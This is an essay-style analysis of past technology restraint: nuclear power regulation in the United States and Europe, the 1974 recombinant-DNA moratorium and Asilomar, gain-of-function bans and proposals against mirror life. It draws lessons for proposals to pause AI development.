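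These losses have to be weighed against any safety gained from the delays. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a working paper, compared American reactors by how long the regulator had spent reviewing their operating licenses. A 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer reportable safety events per month, even after controlling for many other differences. So the reviews seem to have improved safety. But most reportable events harm nobody, and the reviews would have had to prevent a great many of them to outweigh thousands of deaths a year from coal smoke.

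The caution also outlasted the reasons for it. By the late 1980s, some environmentalists had begun to see reactors as an answer to global warming, manufacturers had safer designs, and the NRC was working on replacing its two permissions with one, but construction did not resume for another quarter of a century. People who want to pause AI until it is safe need a way to restart development, and the nuclear case suggests that lifting the restrictions may not be enough.

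### The revival

The two reactors that utilities did build are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction began in 2013. By 2020 the estimated cost had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion. Jacopo Buongiorno, a nuclear engineer at MIT, told the MIT Climate Portal that some of the increase was inevitable with a design new to the country. He also blamed a rush to start building before the detailed design was complete, partly to meet the deadline for government incentives. The owners of a similar pair in South Carolina abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

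Since then both parties have tried to make reactors easier to build. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, is meant to speed up the deployment of new kinds of reactor. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders meant to quadruple the country's nuclear electricity within 25 years. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that his administration blames the NRC for "50 years of overregulation" and is reducing the agency's independence. One order directs the NRC to limit when it can demand design changes during construction. Pielke points out that Congress has not written this limit into law, so a later president could remove it.

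Much of the new demand comes from AI. Data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Carnegie expects their share to reach 12% by 2028. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI are all backing nuclear power to supply them. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the schedule is impossible, because AI companies want five to 50 gigawatts more by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. They fear that governments will respond by weakening safety rules, such as the principle that plants must keep radiation as low as they reasonably can, and they object to using an AI arms race to justify this. Fear of losing a race is again a reason to hurry nuclear power, as it was in Murray's speech seventy years ago, and the belief that AI cannot wait is helping to undo restraints on it.

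Local opposition also continues. Amazon arranged to take power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for a nearby data center. After people in the area objected, it had to agree to draw power from the public grid instead.

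## Nuclear power in Europe: countries that voted it out and one that did not

In several European countries, voters or parliaments decided to stop building reactors, a decision nobody in authority made in the United States. Some of these countries also gave up reactors that already worked. France had large protests too, but went on to build more reactors than any of its neighbors.

### Austria, Sweden and Italy

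Austria's parliament had voted unanimously for nuclear power, and in April 1972 builders started on the first of three planned plants, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. In 1976 the government began a campaign to teach citizens about nuclear power's benefits and safety. The campaign started an argument instead, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum, which he expected to win. He hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave supporters of the conservative opposition another reason to vote no.

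On 5 November 1978, 50.47% of voters rejected the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The plant was already finished, at a cost of 5.2 billion schillings (about €1.4 billion in today's money), and it has never run. Power companies built a coal-fired plant nearby. Parliament banned nuclear power the month after the vote, which has kept it out of Austria for 48 years. The vote was partly about Kreisky, but he did not resign, and he won the next election.

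Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. It had six working reactors and six more finished or under construction. The ballot offered three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. Two would let all 12 reactors run and then close them as jobs and welfare permitted. These two differed mainly over public ownership and energy saving, and won 39.1% and 18.9% of the vote. The third, which would close the six working reactors within ten years and open no others, won 38.7%. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for the last closure.

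By 1985 all 12 reactors were running, twice as many as on the day of the vote. Only two had closed by 2010, both at Barsebäck, and that year parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors. The referendum prevented expansion beyond those 12 reactors for decades, but the phase-out that every option promised did not happen on time. The deadline was thirty years away, so the closures were left to politicians who had not made the promise.

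Italy voted on three questions about nuclear power on 8 November 1987, the year after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread fallout over much of Europe. The questions were technical. They covered the government's power to choose sites when regions failed to, payments to towns that accepted plants, and whether the state utility could join nuclear projects abroad. The anti-nuclear side won between 70% and 80% on each, according to AI Impacts. None of the questions asked whether to close a plant, but politicians took the result as a verdict on the whole technology. Italy had shut all four of its reactors by 1990.

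### France builds anyway

France chose nuclear power without a vote. On 6 March 1974, a few months after the oil embargo began, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan to get most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. Neither the public nor parliament had debated it. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered long series of nearly identical reactors and connected 58 of them to the grid between 1977 and 1999. They came to supply over 70% of French electricity.

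Many people in France opposed nuclear power. On 31 July 1977, tens of thousands marched on Creys-Malville, near Lyon, where the state was building Superphénix, a reactor meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. The police fired grenades, one of which killed Vital Michalon, a young teacher. About a hundred people were injured. Construction continued, and the reactor began supplying power in 1986.

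French protesters won some of their campaigns, usually after an election. François Mitterrand cancelled a plant planned for Plogoff, in Brittany, when he became president in 1981, though he kept most of the nuclear program. Lionel Jospin's government, a coalition that included the Greens, decided to close the Superphénix reactor in 1997. A 2015 law required France to cut nuclear power's share of its electricity from 75% to 50% by 2025. In November 2017 the government called the target unrealistic, and parliament has since dropped it.

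### Kitschelt's explanation

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt tried to explain such differences in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compared the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The four movements had similar goals, so he looked for the explanation in their countries' political systems. He asked how open each system was to new demands, which depended on factors such as the number of parties, the legislature's independence and interest groups' access to ministers. He also asked how well each government could carry out its policies. A centralized state with control over energy companies and finance could do this more easily than one whose courts and regional governments could block its policies.

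| | Government can carry out its policy | Others can easily block it |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to outsiders** | Sweden | United States |
| **Closed to outsiders** | France | West Germany |

On this account, the openness of a political system shapes how people protest. Swedes and Americans worked through parties, hearings, petitions and lawsuits because these had some chance of working. The French and West Germans, who had less access, more often occupied sites and fought the police. A government's capacity to carry out policy shapes what protest achieves. Sweden's parties took up the issue and changed national policy. In the United States and West Germany, opponents couldn't get the government to abandon nuclear power, but they stalled the programs by delaying plants one at a time. The French government could ignore its opponents and build what it wanted.

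Kitschelt's evidence was the history of the four movements, their tactics, and how far each country's construction fell short of its plans. Four countries are a small sample for this theory. Its two yes-or-no features give four combinations, and he had one country for each, so almost any pattern of results would have fitted some version of the argument. The argument may also be circular, because delayed reactors are both a sign that a government is weak and the outcome its weakness is supposed to explain. The countries differed in other ways too. France had little coal or oil. American utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors because demand had slowed and borrowing was expensive, and neither depended much on how open Congress was to protesters.

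In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Felix Kolb tested a wider range of causes on 18 rich countries in the period before Chernobyl. He found that political institutions, public opinion, conflict among the elite and how achievable the movement's goals were all mattered, in a combination that depended on what the movement wanted. These findings fit Austria better than Kitschelt's scheme alone does. Austria's parliament had unanimously supported nuclear power, and the country gave up its plant only after the main parties split over it.

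Kitschelt argued that a closed political system pushes protesters to try to change the system itself. This fits Germany, where protesters helped found the Greens, a party that eventually entered the national government. But Germany reversed its nuclear policy twice between 2002 and 2011 under the same constitution, and institutions that hardly changed can't explain those reversals.

### Germany and Fukushima

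Germany's anti-nuclear movement began with local protests. In 1975, 28,000 people occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, in the southwest, and stopped the plant from being built, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021). The Green Party formed in 1980. No company started building a new reactor in West Germany after 1982, and Chernobyl turned most of the public against nuclear power.

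In 1998 Germany's Greens joined a government led by the Social Democrats. Two years later the government reached a deal with the utilities, which became law in 2002. The law banned new plants and limited how much electricity each existing one could produce before closing. The limits were based on an average life of 32 years, so the last plant would close in about 2022. Angela Merkel, then leader of the opposition, called the deal a "destruction of national property". As chancellor she undid much of it in 2010, extending the lives of seven reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by 14.

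On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within four days Merkel had suspended the extensions and ordered the oldest reactors offline for three months. About 250,000 people protested across Germany. On 27 March her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a rich state it had governed for 58 years, and the Greens took the premiership. In June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022.

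Germans learned little about their own reactors from the accident. World Nuclear News' *A guide* notes that the government's reactor safety commission reviewed all 17 after Fukushima and gave them a safety assurance. But voters now felt differently about the risk, two weeks before an important election and a few months after an unpopular extension. The exit was also less of a panic than it looked from abroad. Merkel mostly went back to a date that her opponents had negotiated 11 years earlier, so much of the work of stopping the technology had been done before the accident.

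Italy reacted even more strongly. Its government had been planning new reactors since 2008, and had put the cost of abandoning the old ones at more than €50 billion. In June 2011, 94% of voters rejected the plan. Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors as they aged. Japan switched off all its reactors, then began restarting some a few years later. France, Britain and Finland kept their programs despite the same news from Japan.

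Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut off much of Germany's gas, and the government kept the last three reactors running through one more winter. They closed on 15 April 2023. Support for the phase-out had fallen from 54% in a June 2011 poll for the broadcaster ARD to 34% in April 2023, while opposition had risen from 43% to about 60%.

### What the German phase-out cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the reactor closures from 2011 to 2017. Wind and solar power were growing quickly and fuel prices were changing, so comparing Germany before and after the closures would not have isolated their effect. Instead, they trained a machine-learning model to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, weather, fuel prices and the plant's own characteristics. They ran it twice for every hour, once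 without the closed reactors and once with them still working, and took the difference. In tests on data not used to train the model, it explained 93% of the variation in plants' output.

The closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it (28.5), and the rest came from imports (10.2), gas (8.3) and lignite, an especially dirty kind of coal. Carbon dioxide emissions from power plants were 13% higher than they would otherwise have been. Wholesale electricity prices rose by only about 4%, and most of the cost came from air pollution:

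| Effect of the closures | Cost per year, in billions of 2017 dollars |
|---|---|
| Early deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 a ton of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher operating and import costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| **Total (after rounding)** | **12.2** |

The first line represents about 1,100 deaths a year, each valued at $7.9 million. It is both the largest figure and the least certain. When Jarvis and colleagues estimated deaths from pollution monitor readings instead of plants' reported emissions, the cost came to $4.3 billion. When they valued each life at only $3 million, the total fell to $6.4 billion. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that this version used data up to 2019.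 The often-quoted $12 billion is above their final range.

The estimated risk of an accident does not appear to justify even the lower cost of the phase-out. The working paper assumes that the phase-out removes reactors over 21 years, and that an accident on the scale of Fukushima costs $750 billion, the top of the range it cites. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out costs about $250 billion in all, so it would break even if there were a one-in-three chance of such an accident in Germany. At €3 billion a year, the chance would have to be about 9%. One estimate that Jarvis and colleagues cite gives a 50% chance of an accident that size somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so even at the more pessimistic end of that estimate, its own risk over 21 years was about 1%. With that risk, an accident would have to cost some $7 trillion for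 the phase-out to break even at the lower cost. Someone who is very averse to disasters might still choose the phase-out despite its high cost.

Defenders of the policy say that wind and solar power filled the gap. Graichen and Hein (2021), in *10 years after Fukushima*, a presentation for the think tank Agora Energiewende, point out that nuclear output fell by 76 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2020 while renewable output rose by 150. Coal use fell as well. They concede that coal use would have fallen sooner if the reactors had stayed on and renewables had grown just as fast, but they doubt that renewables would have grown so fast without the phase-out.

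This doubt is central to the dispute. The phase-out would have had to cause about half of the growth in renewables for them to have fully replaced the reactors by 2020. After Fukushima, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% of electricity to 35%. When Jarvis and colleagues attributed that whole increase to the phase-out, their estimate of the phase-out's annual cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. A much larger effect on renewables is hard to believe, because Germany was already subsidizing them heavily before 2011.

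There is the same disagreement about the last three reactors. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* on the first year without them reports that renewable output rose by more than the 30 terawatt-hours the reactors had produced, and that coal use was the lowest in over half a century. Germany also became a net importer of electricity, mainly because power was cheaper abroad. The consultancy Prognos estimated that keeping the reactors would have cut household bills by about 1%. These figures refute the predictions of blackouts and soaring prices, but they do not show what another 30 terawatt-hours of low-carbon power would have displaced. In *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report from the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues conclude that fossil fuels replaced almost all of the output lost since 2011, because they assume Germany would have built the renewables anyway.

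Most of this harm fell on people who did not see it as harm. In 2015, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deaths from coal pollution can't be traced to individual plants, while the accident at Fukushima was widely known. The utilities that owned the reactors objected, but they also owned coal and gas plants, and Jarvis and colleagues calculate that the profits of Germany's coal plants rose by about $0.7 billion a year.

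### The reversals

Europe began to abandon its nuclear phase-outs in 2022, when Russian gas stopped being a cheap substitute for nuclear power. Belgium had passed a law in 2003 to close its seven reactors by 2025. In March 2022 its government decided to keep two of them for another ten years, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the law by a large majority. Two other reactors still closed that autumn because their owner had long planned for the closures.

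At the start of 2024, Sweden removed its limit on the number of reactors and allowed them on new sites. Its government wants the equivalent of ten large new reactors by 2045, and parliament has approved state loans to help pay for them.

Italy's Senate gave final approval on 23 September 2026 to a law preparing for a return to nuclear power, by 81 votes to 51. The lower house had passed it in June. The law gives the government 12 months to write rules for building and running nuclear plants, but does not authorize any plant or choose any site (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026). Ministers cite energy security, climate targets and growing demand, including from data centers (Zampano, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). They are counting on small modular reactors, which companies would build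 largely in factories. Italians had voted against nuclear power in two earlier referendums, but there was no referendum on this law.

Spain may be the next country to reverse a nuclear phase-out. In 2019 it planned to close all its reactors, which supply about a fifth of its electricity, by 2035. Conservative parties that favor nuclear power won the general election of 29 November 2026, although energy was by no means the deciding issue, according to Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026). Germany has not restarted any reactors, but a group of former plant managers wrote to the government in June 2026 that doing so was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

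So far these reversals have saved some existing reactors and changed many laws, but they have not led to large-scale construction of new plants. A government can repeal a ban much faster than the country can replace the engineers and suppliers it lost during the ban.

The countries that gave up on restraint did so because gas became expensive and its supply insecure, governments worried more about the climate, and memories of Fukushima faded. People changed their minds about whether nuclear power was worth having, not about whether it could be restrained, so this is not a case of self-fulfilling pessimism.

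### A neighbor's reactor

Austria, Italy and Germany all gave up nuclear power without a treaty or a promise from anyone, while countries next door kept it. Austria has held back for nearly half a century. These cases count against the argument, often made by people who say AI cannot be stopped, that restraint is pointless if others go ahead.

As in the American case, countries that gave up nuclear power lost very little when others kept their reactors. Italy even benefited from French reactors. It became one of Europe's largest consumers of power from its neighbors' nuclear plants, which made it easier to go without its own. A country that expected its neighbors to keep building had no reason to build in response. So the European cases also hardly test whether restraint can survive the fear of a rival.

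Giving up nuclear power did not protect a country from accidents at its neighbors' reactors. Chernobyl's fallout reached Austria, which had no working nuclear plant, and Danish governments pressed Sweden for years to close Barsebäck, about 20 kilometers from Copenhagen. If a technology might kill everyone no matter where it was built, one country's restraint would protect its citizens only if it also delayed other countries or persuaded them to hold back.

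Germany's example had some influence elsewhere in Europe. In 2024 a representative of a clean-energy trade association told Heatmap News that Spain should close its reactors because Germany had. "They're the leading economy in Europe," she said. "We are following them." This is one person's account, and Spain had other reasons for its plan. But she expected a smaller country to copy a larger one's restraint, whereas the usual argument about AI is that the smaller country would take advantage of it.

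## Recombinant DNA: the scientists' moratorium of 1974 and what followed

In 1974, a group of American biologists who had invented gene-splicing asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that the group had just learned how to do. Most of the people who tried to stop nuclear power, by contrast, had no part in building it. Lovely counts gene-splicing among his precedents for restraining AI, and it is the one that most resembles a pause AI developers might agree among themselves.

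### The letter

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms into one molecule. They can put this molecule into a bacterium, which copies it each time the cell divides and may make any protein the added DNA codes for.

Most laboratories used the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If a researcher gave *E. coli* a gene for a toxin, or one from a cancer virus, and the bacteria escaped, nobody could predict where the gene would end up.

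The worry began with an experiment planned by Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. As Yi (2025) recounts, she intended to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into bacteria. When Mertz described the plan at a course in June 1971, Robert Pollack, one of the teachers, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe.

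Two years later, a newly discovered enzyme had made the technique much easier. It cut DNA to leave "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it would join. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer told colleagues that he and Stanley Cohen had used it to combine two sets of genes for antibiotic resistance. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and that the academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at MIT in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

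Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked researchers who wanted to put other animal DNA into bacteria only to think carefully first. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of this research, to write safety guidelines, and called for an international conference within months.

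Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. That can only be true of open research, because the Soviet Union was then secretly expanding its work on biological weapons and the letter in *Science* provided no way to check compliance.

### Asilomar

About 90 American scientists and 60 from 12 other countries met at the Asilomar conference center in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium and, if so, on what terms. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without the strict categories one working group proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, asked him what had changed in six months.

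On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how negligence and strict liability might apply if an experiment hurt someone. One suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. Fredrickson, who ran NIH during the controversy that followed, writes that the session made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started. The organizers stayed up that night to draft a statement. The next morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly that the pause was over and that work should go on with safeguards. When Berg called a final vote, only four or five people opposed the whole statement. Two of them, Watson and Cohen, had signed the letter that began the pause. Cohen objected to supporting wording he had not seen. Goodwill alone probably would not have sustained the pause, then seven months old, for years.

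*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records the principle the participants settled on, that containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". Standards would be strictest at the beginning and change as people learned more. Some experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes, and batches of more than 10 liters that could make something harmful. NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference.

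### The containment levels

NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. For each kind of experiment they specified a physical level of containment:

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| **P1** | Standard microbiological practice |
| **P2** | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| **P3** | Controlled access, and low air pressure so that air leaks in and not out |
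| **P4** | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, as for the deadliest known pathogens |

They also specified a biological level. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 meant a strain that scientists had genetically weakened so that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

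A liter of dense *E. coli* culture holds roughly a trillion cells. If someone spilled that much of an EK2 strain, about 10,000 cells would survive. The weakened strain greatly reduced the danger but did not remove it, so the guidelines combined it with physical barriers, and large batches still worried people.

Biological containment, the use of weakened organisms, was largely a product of Asilomar. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, led a session on it, and that night several participants designed a safer virus to carry genes. Weakened organisms let researchers do more in ordinary laboratories, which mattered because few institutions had anything like a P4 facility. The Asilomar statement had already graded experiments by the containment they required. Random pieces of mammal DNA might contain hidden viruses that infect people, so cloning them required weakened bacteria and the second-strictest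 kind of laboratory. Cloning frog DNA required only the second-lowest level.

### Cambridge and Congress

The scientists went home thinking they had reassured the public. Time's *Doomsday* reports that newspapers, which had paid little attention before, instead ran scare headlines, and that Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later.

The angriest dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". On 7 July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on work at containment levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three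 months.

Meanwhile, a board of residents met twice a week to study the question. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, says that the board's seven members included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, and that none of them had done biological research. They heard both sides, and in December they unanimously recommended allowing the research under a version of the NIH guidelines. The council passed an ordinance to that effect in 1977. Vellucci had fought for a ban, but The Harvard Crimson reported that he voted for the ordinance. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws.

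Congress considered at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 and passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, much as the government already licensed nuclear reactors. It died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it in 1977 after biologists lobbied him intensely. They included Zinder, who had wanted scientists to stop voluntarily but did not want a legislature to make them.

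By then the evidence had begun to favor looser rules. A scientific meeting in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous one. NIH eased the requirements for *E. coli* from January 1979, because no experiment had done any harm, and left more enforcement to universities. The guidelines have lasted 50 years, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work.

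### Why the stop held

Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and their leaders knew each other. Boyer, Cohen and Berg, who were well ahead of almost everyone else, signed the letter. A scientist considering stopping therefore had less reason to fear being overtaken, because the people most likely to overtake her had publicly promised not to do these experiments. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped his own experiments within a month and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum asking for even tighter restrictions.

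These scientists were intensely competitive, so the pause is some evidence that rivals can hold back together. But they were competing for credit, which, as Fredrickson points out, a scientist gets only by publishing a discovery and letting others check it. Anyone who broke the moratorium to win the race would have had to reveal the violation in print, which solved much of the problem of verifying compliance. A company that secretly trains a better AI model, however, can profit from it without explaining how it did so.

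NIH also had leverage over most of the field because it could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. No investor or defense ministry was openly offering the same researchers more money to continue, and the Asilomar statement noted that the technique had no practical application yet. A laboratory that broke the pause would have gained little and angered its colleagues.

The pause also restricted very little research. It covered two types of experiment and came with a promised conference, so researchers knew roughly when to expect a decision. The rules that replaced it let researchers do most of what they wanted and gave them a reason to study how dangerous the work was, because evidence of safety would lead to looser restrictions. American nuclear regulation had no such arrangement, and its costs kept rising. However, a seven-month pause is little evidence of whether scientists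 could have agreed to stop for ten years.

### The criticisms

Berg chose everyone who attended Asilomar, and nearly all of them were molecular biologists. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, told the participants in an open letter that decisions like these "must not be made without public participation" and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. They also didn't take up wider questions, such as whether people should alter human genes, a question that returned decades later with embryo editing. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff complained that NIH had a conflict of interest because it both funded and regulated the research, the same objection that had helped to end the Atomic Energy Commission.

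Defenders of Asilomar can answer that 16 journalists attended, and that a narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach any agreement in three and a half days. NIH later opened its advisory committee's deliberations to the public and in 1978 added lay members, including a former congressman as chairman. Fredrickson had feared that the lay members would not understand the science, but he came to think that they calmed the politics. The Cambridge review is a better defense, because a board with no biologists reached much the same conclusion as Asilomar. But the board took only four months, which suggests that the scientists could have involved the public without much delay.

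Critics also saw self-regulation as a way to avoid the law, with considerable justification. At Asilomar, Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, said he worried that the recommendations would end up as legislation, and biologists later lobbied successfully against the bills. Fredrickson defended guidelines on the grounds that NIH could revise them quickly as knowledge improved, while Congress might take years to loosen a statute. The danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared, and the flexibility was useful. If the danger had been larger, the weak point would have been private laboratories, which did not depend on NIH's money. The National Library of Medicine says that other federal agencies made the few that existed comply.

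Speaking up had a downside for the scientists. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the pause as an admission of guilt, reasoning that scientists would not accept limits on their work unless it was dangerous. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* reports that when an interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted his warning, he tried to avoid the question, then said "in that time and place it was the right thing to do". Researchers in other fields could easily conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

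The feared harm never appeared, and people still disagree about what that means. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) puts the pessimists "on the wrong side of history" but also credits biologists' extreme care with preventing disaster. The best evidence comes from the years after 1979, when strict containment was relaxed. If containment had been what kept people safe, relaxing it should have led to some accidents with engineered *E. coli*, but researchers have since done a great many such experiments without causing an epidemic. So the alarm was probably false for most of the work. This evidence doesn't cover toxin genes or deadly pathogens, which stayed under tighter rules.

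Fredrickson thinks it is unfair to judge Asilomar by what people learned later, so he counts neither the absence of harm nor the enormous benefits as evidence. Given what was known in 1975, a short pause was a modest precaution against an unknown and possibly severe risk. It also did not set the field back much. American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold research permits in Cambridge alone. Some came partly because the city already had clear rules.

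### Gain-of-function research

The disputed kind of gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or evading a vaccine. Scientists do it to learn which natural viruses might cause the next pandemic. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause in January 2012 and ended it a year later.

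The government's pause followed a series of accidents. In 2014 workers at a federal laboratory mishandled live anthrax, others sent out a harmless flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and someone found old vials of smallpox in a cardboard box. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had money to stop voluntarily. NIH exempted some projects and lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new system of case-by-case review replaced it.

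The Covid-19 pandemic, and the suspicion that it began in a laboratory, brought the restrictions back. President Trump ordered a new halt in May 2025. On 28 July 2026 the government banned all federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, as announced in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the ban covers work that could seriously harm society and carries a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. Agencies had until late November to publish detailed rules, and projects already under suspicion had to stay suspended until the rules and a new independent review board were in place.

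SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will confuse people about what they may study. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the ban could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

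Here too the government's control over funding made restraint possible, but the field was much more divided than in 1974. The restraint was also mostly unilateral. The US government can refuse to fund such work abroad, and now does so more often, but it cannot stop a foreign government from funding it. It paused this research, allowed it again and then imposed a wider ban almost 15 years after the ferret experiments, which is evidence that a technology can still be restrained after people have started to use it.

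### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of these opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution cannot produce one from existing life.

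In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries asked the world not to build mirror bacteria. They argued in *Science* that these bacteria might evade immune systems, which evolved to recognize ordinary bacteria, as well as the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. Most antibiotics would not work against them. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and crops and spread through the environment permanently. Two of the scientists write in Think Global Health that some of the 38 had spent years working toward the technology they were now warning against. They think someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years.

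Their proposal for mirror life was stricter than Asilomar's rules. They said that nobody should create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life is safe. Under Asilomar's rules, scientists could learn about the risks by doing experiments with weakened bacteria behind barriers, and they relaxed the rules when the results were reassuring. With mirror life, the most informative experiment would be to create it, and one escape might be irreversible.

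Little would be lost by not creating mirror life. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. The main practical use would be to manufacture mirror molecules for medicine, and chemists could probably make enough of those without living cells. No company has a product to defend, and researchers have time to think.

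Agreeing where to stop is harder. A ban on the finished mirror organism would come too late if anyone could assemble it from legal parts, but many of those parts are useful. According to the World Health Organization, some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins. BBC Science Focus quotes a March 2026 finding by the UN's scientific advisory board that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The board expects further progress to make mirror life cheaper to create and to let more people attempt it. A limit set now would need to restrain only a few well-equipped laboratories, as in 1974.

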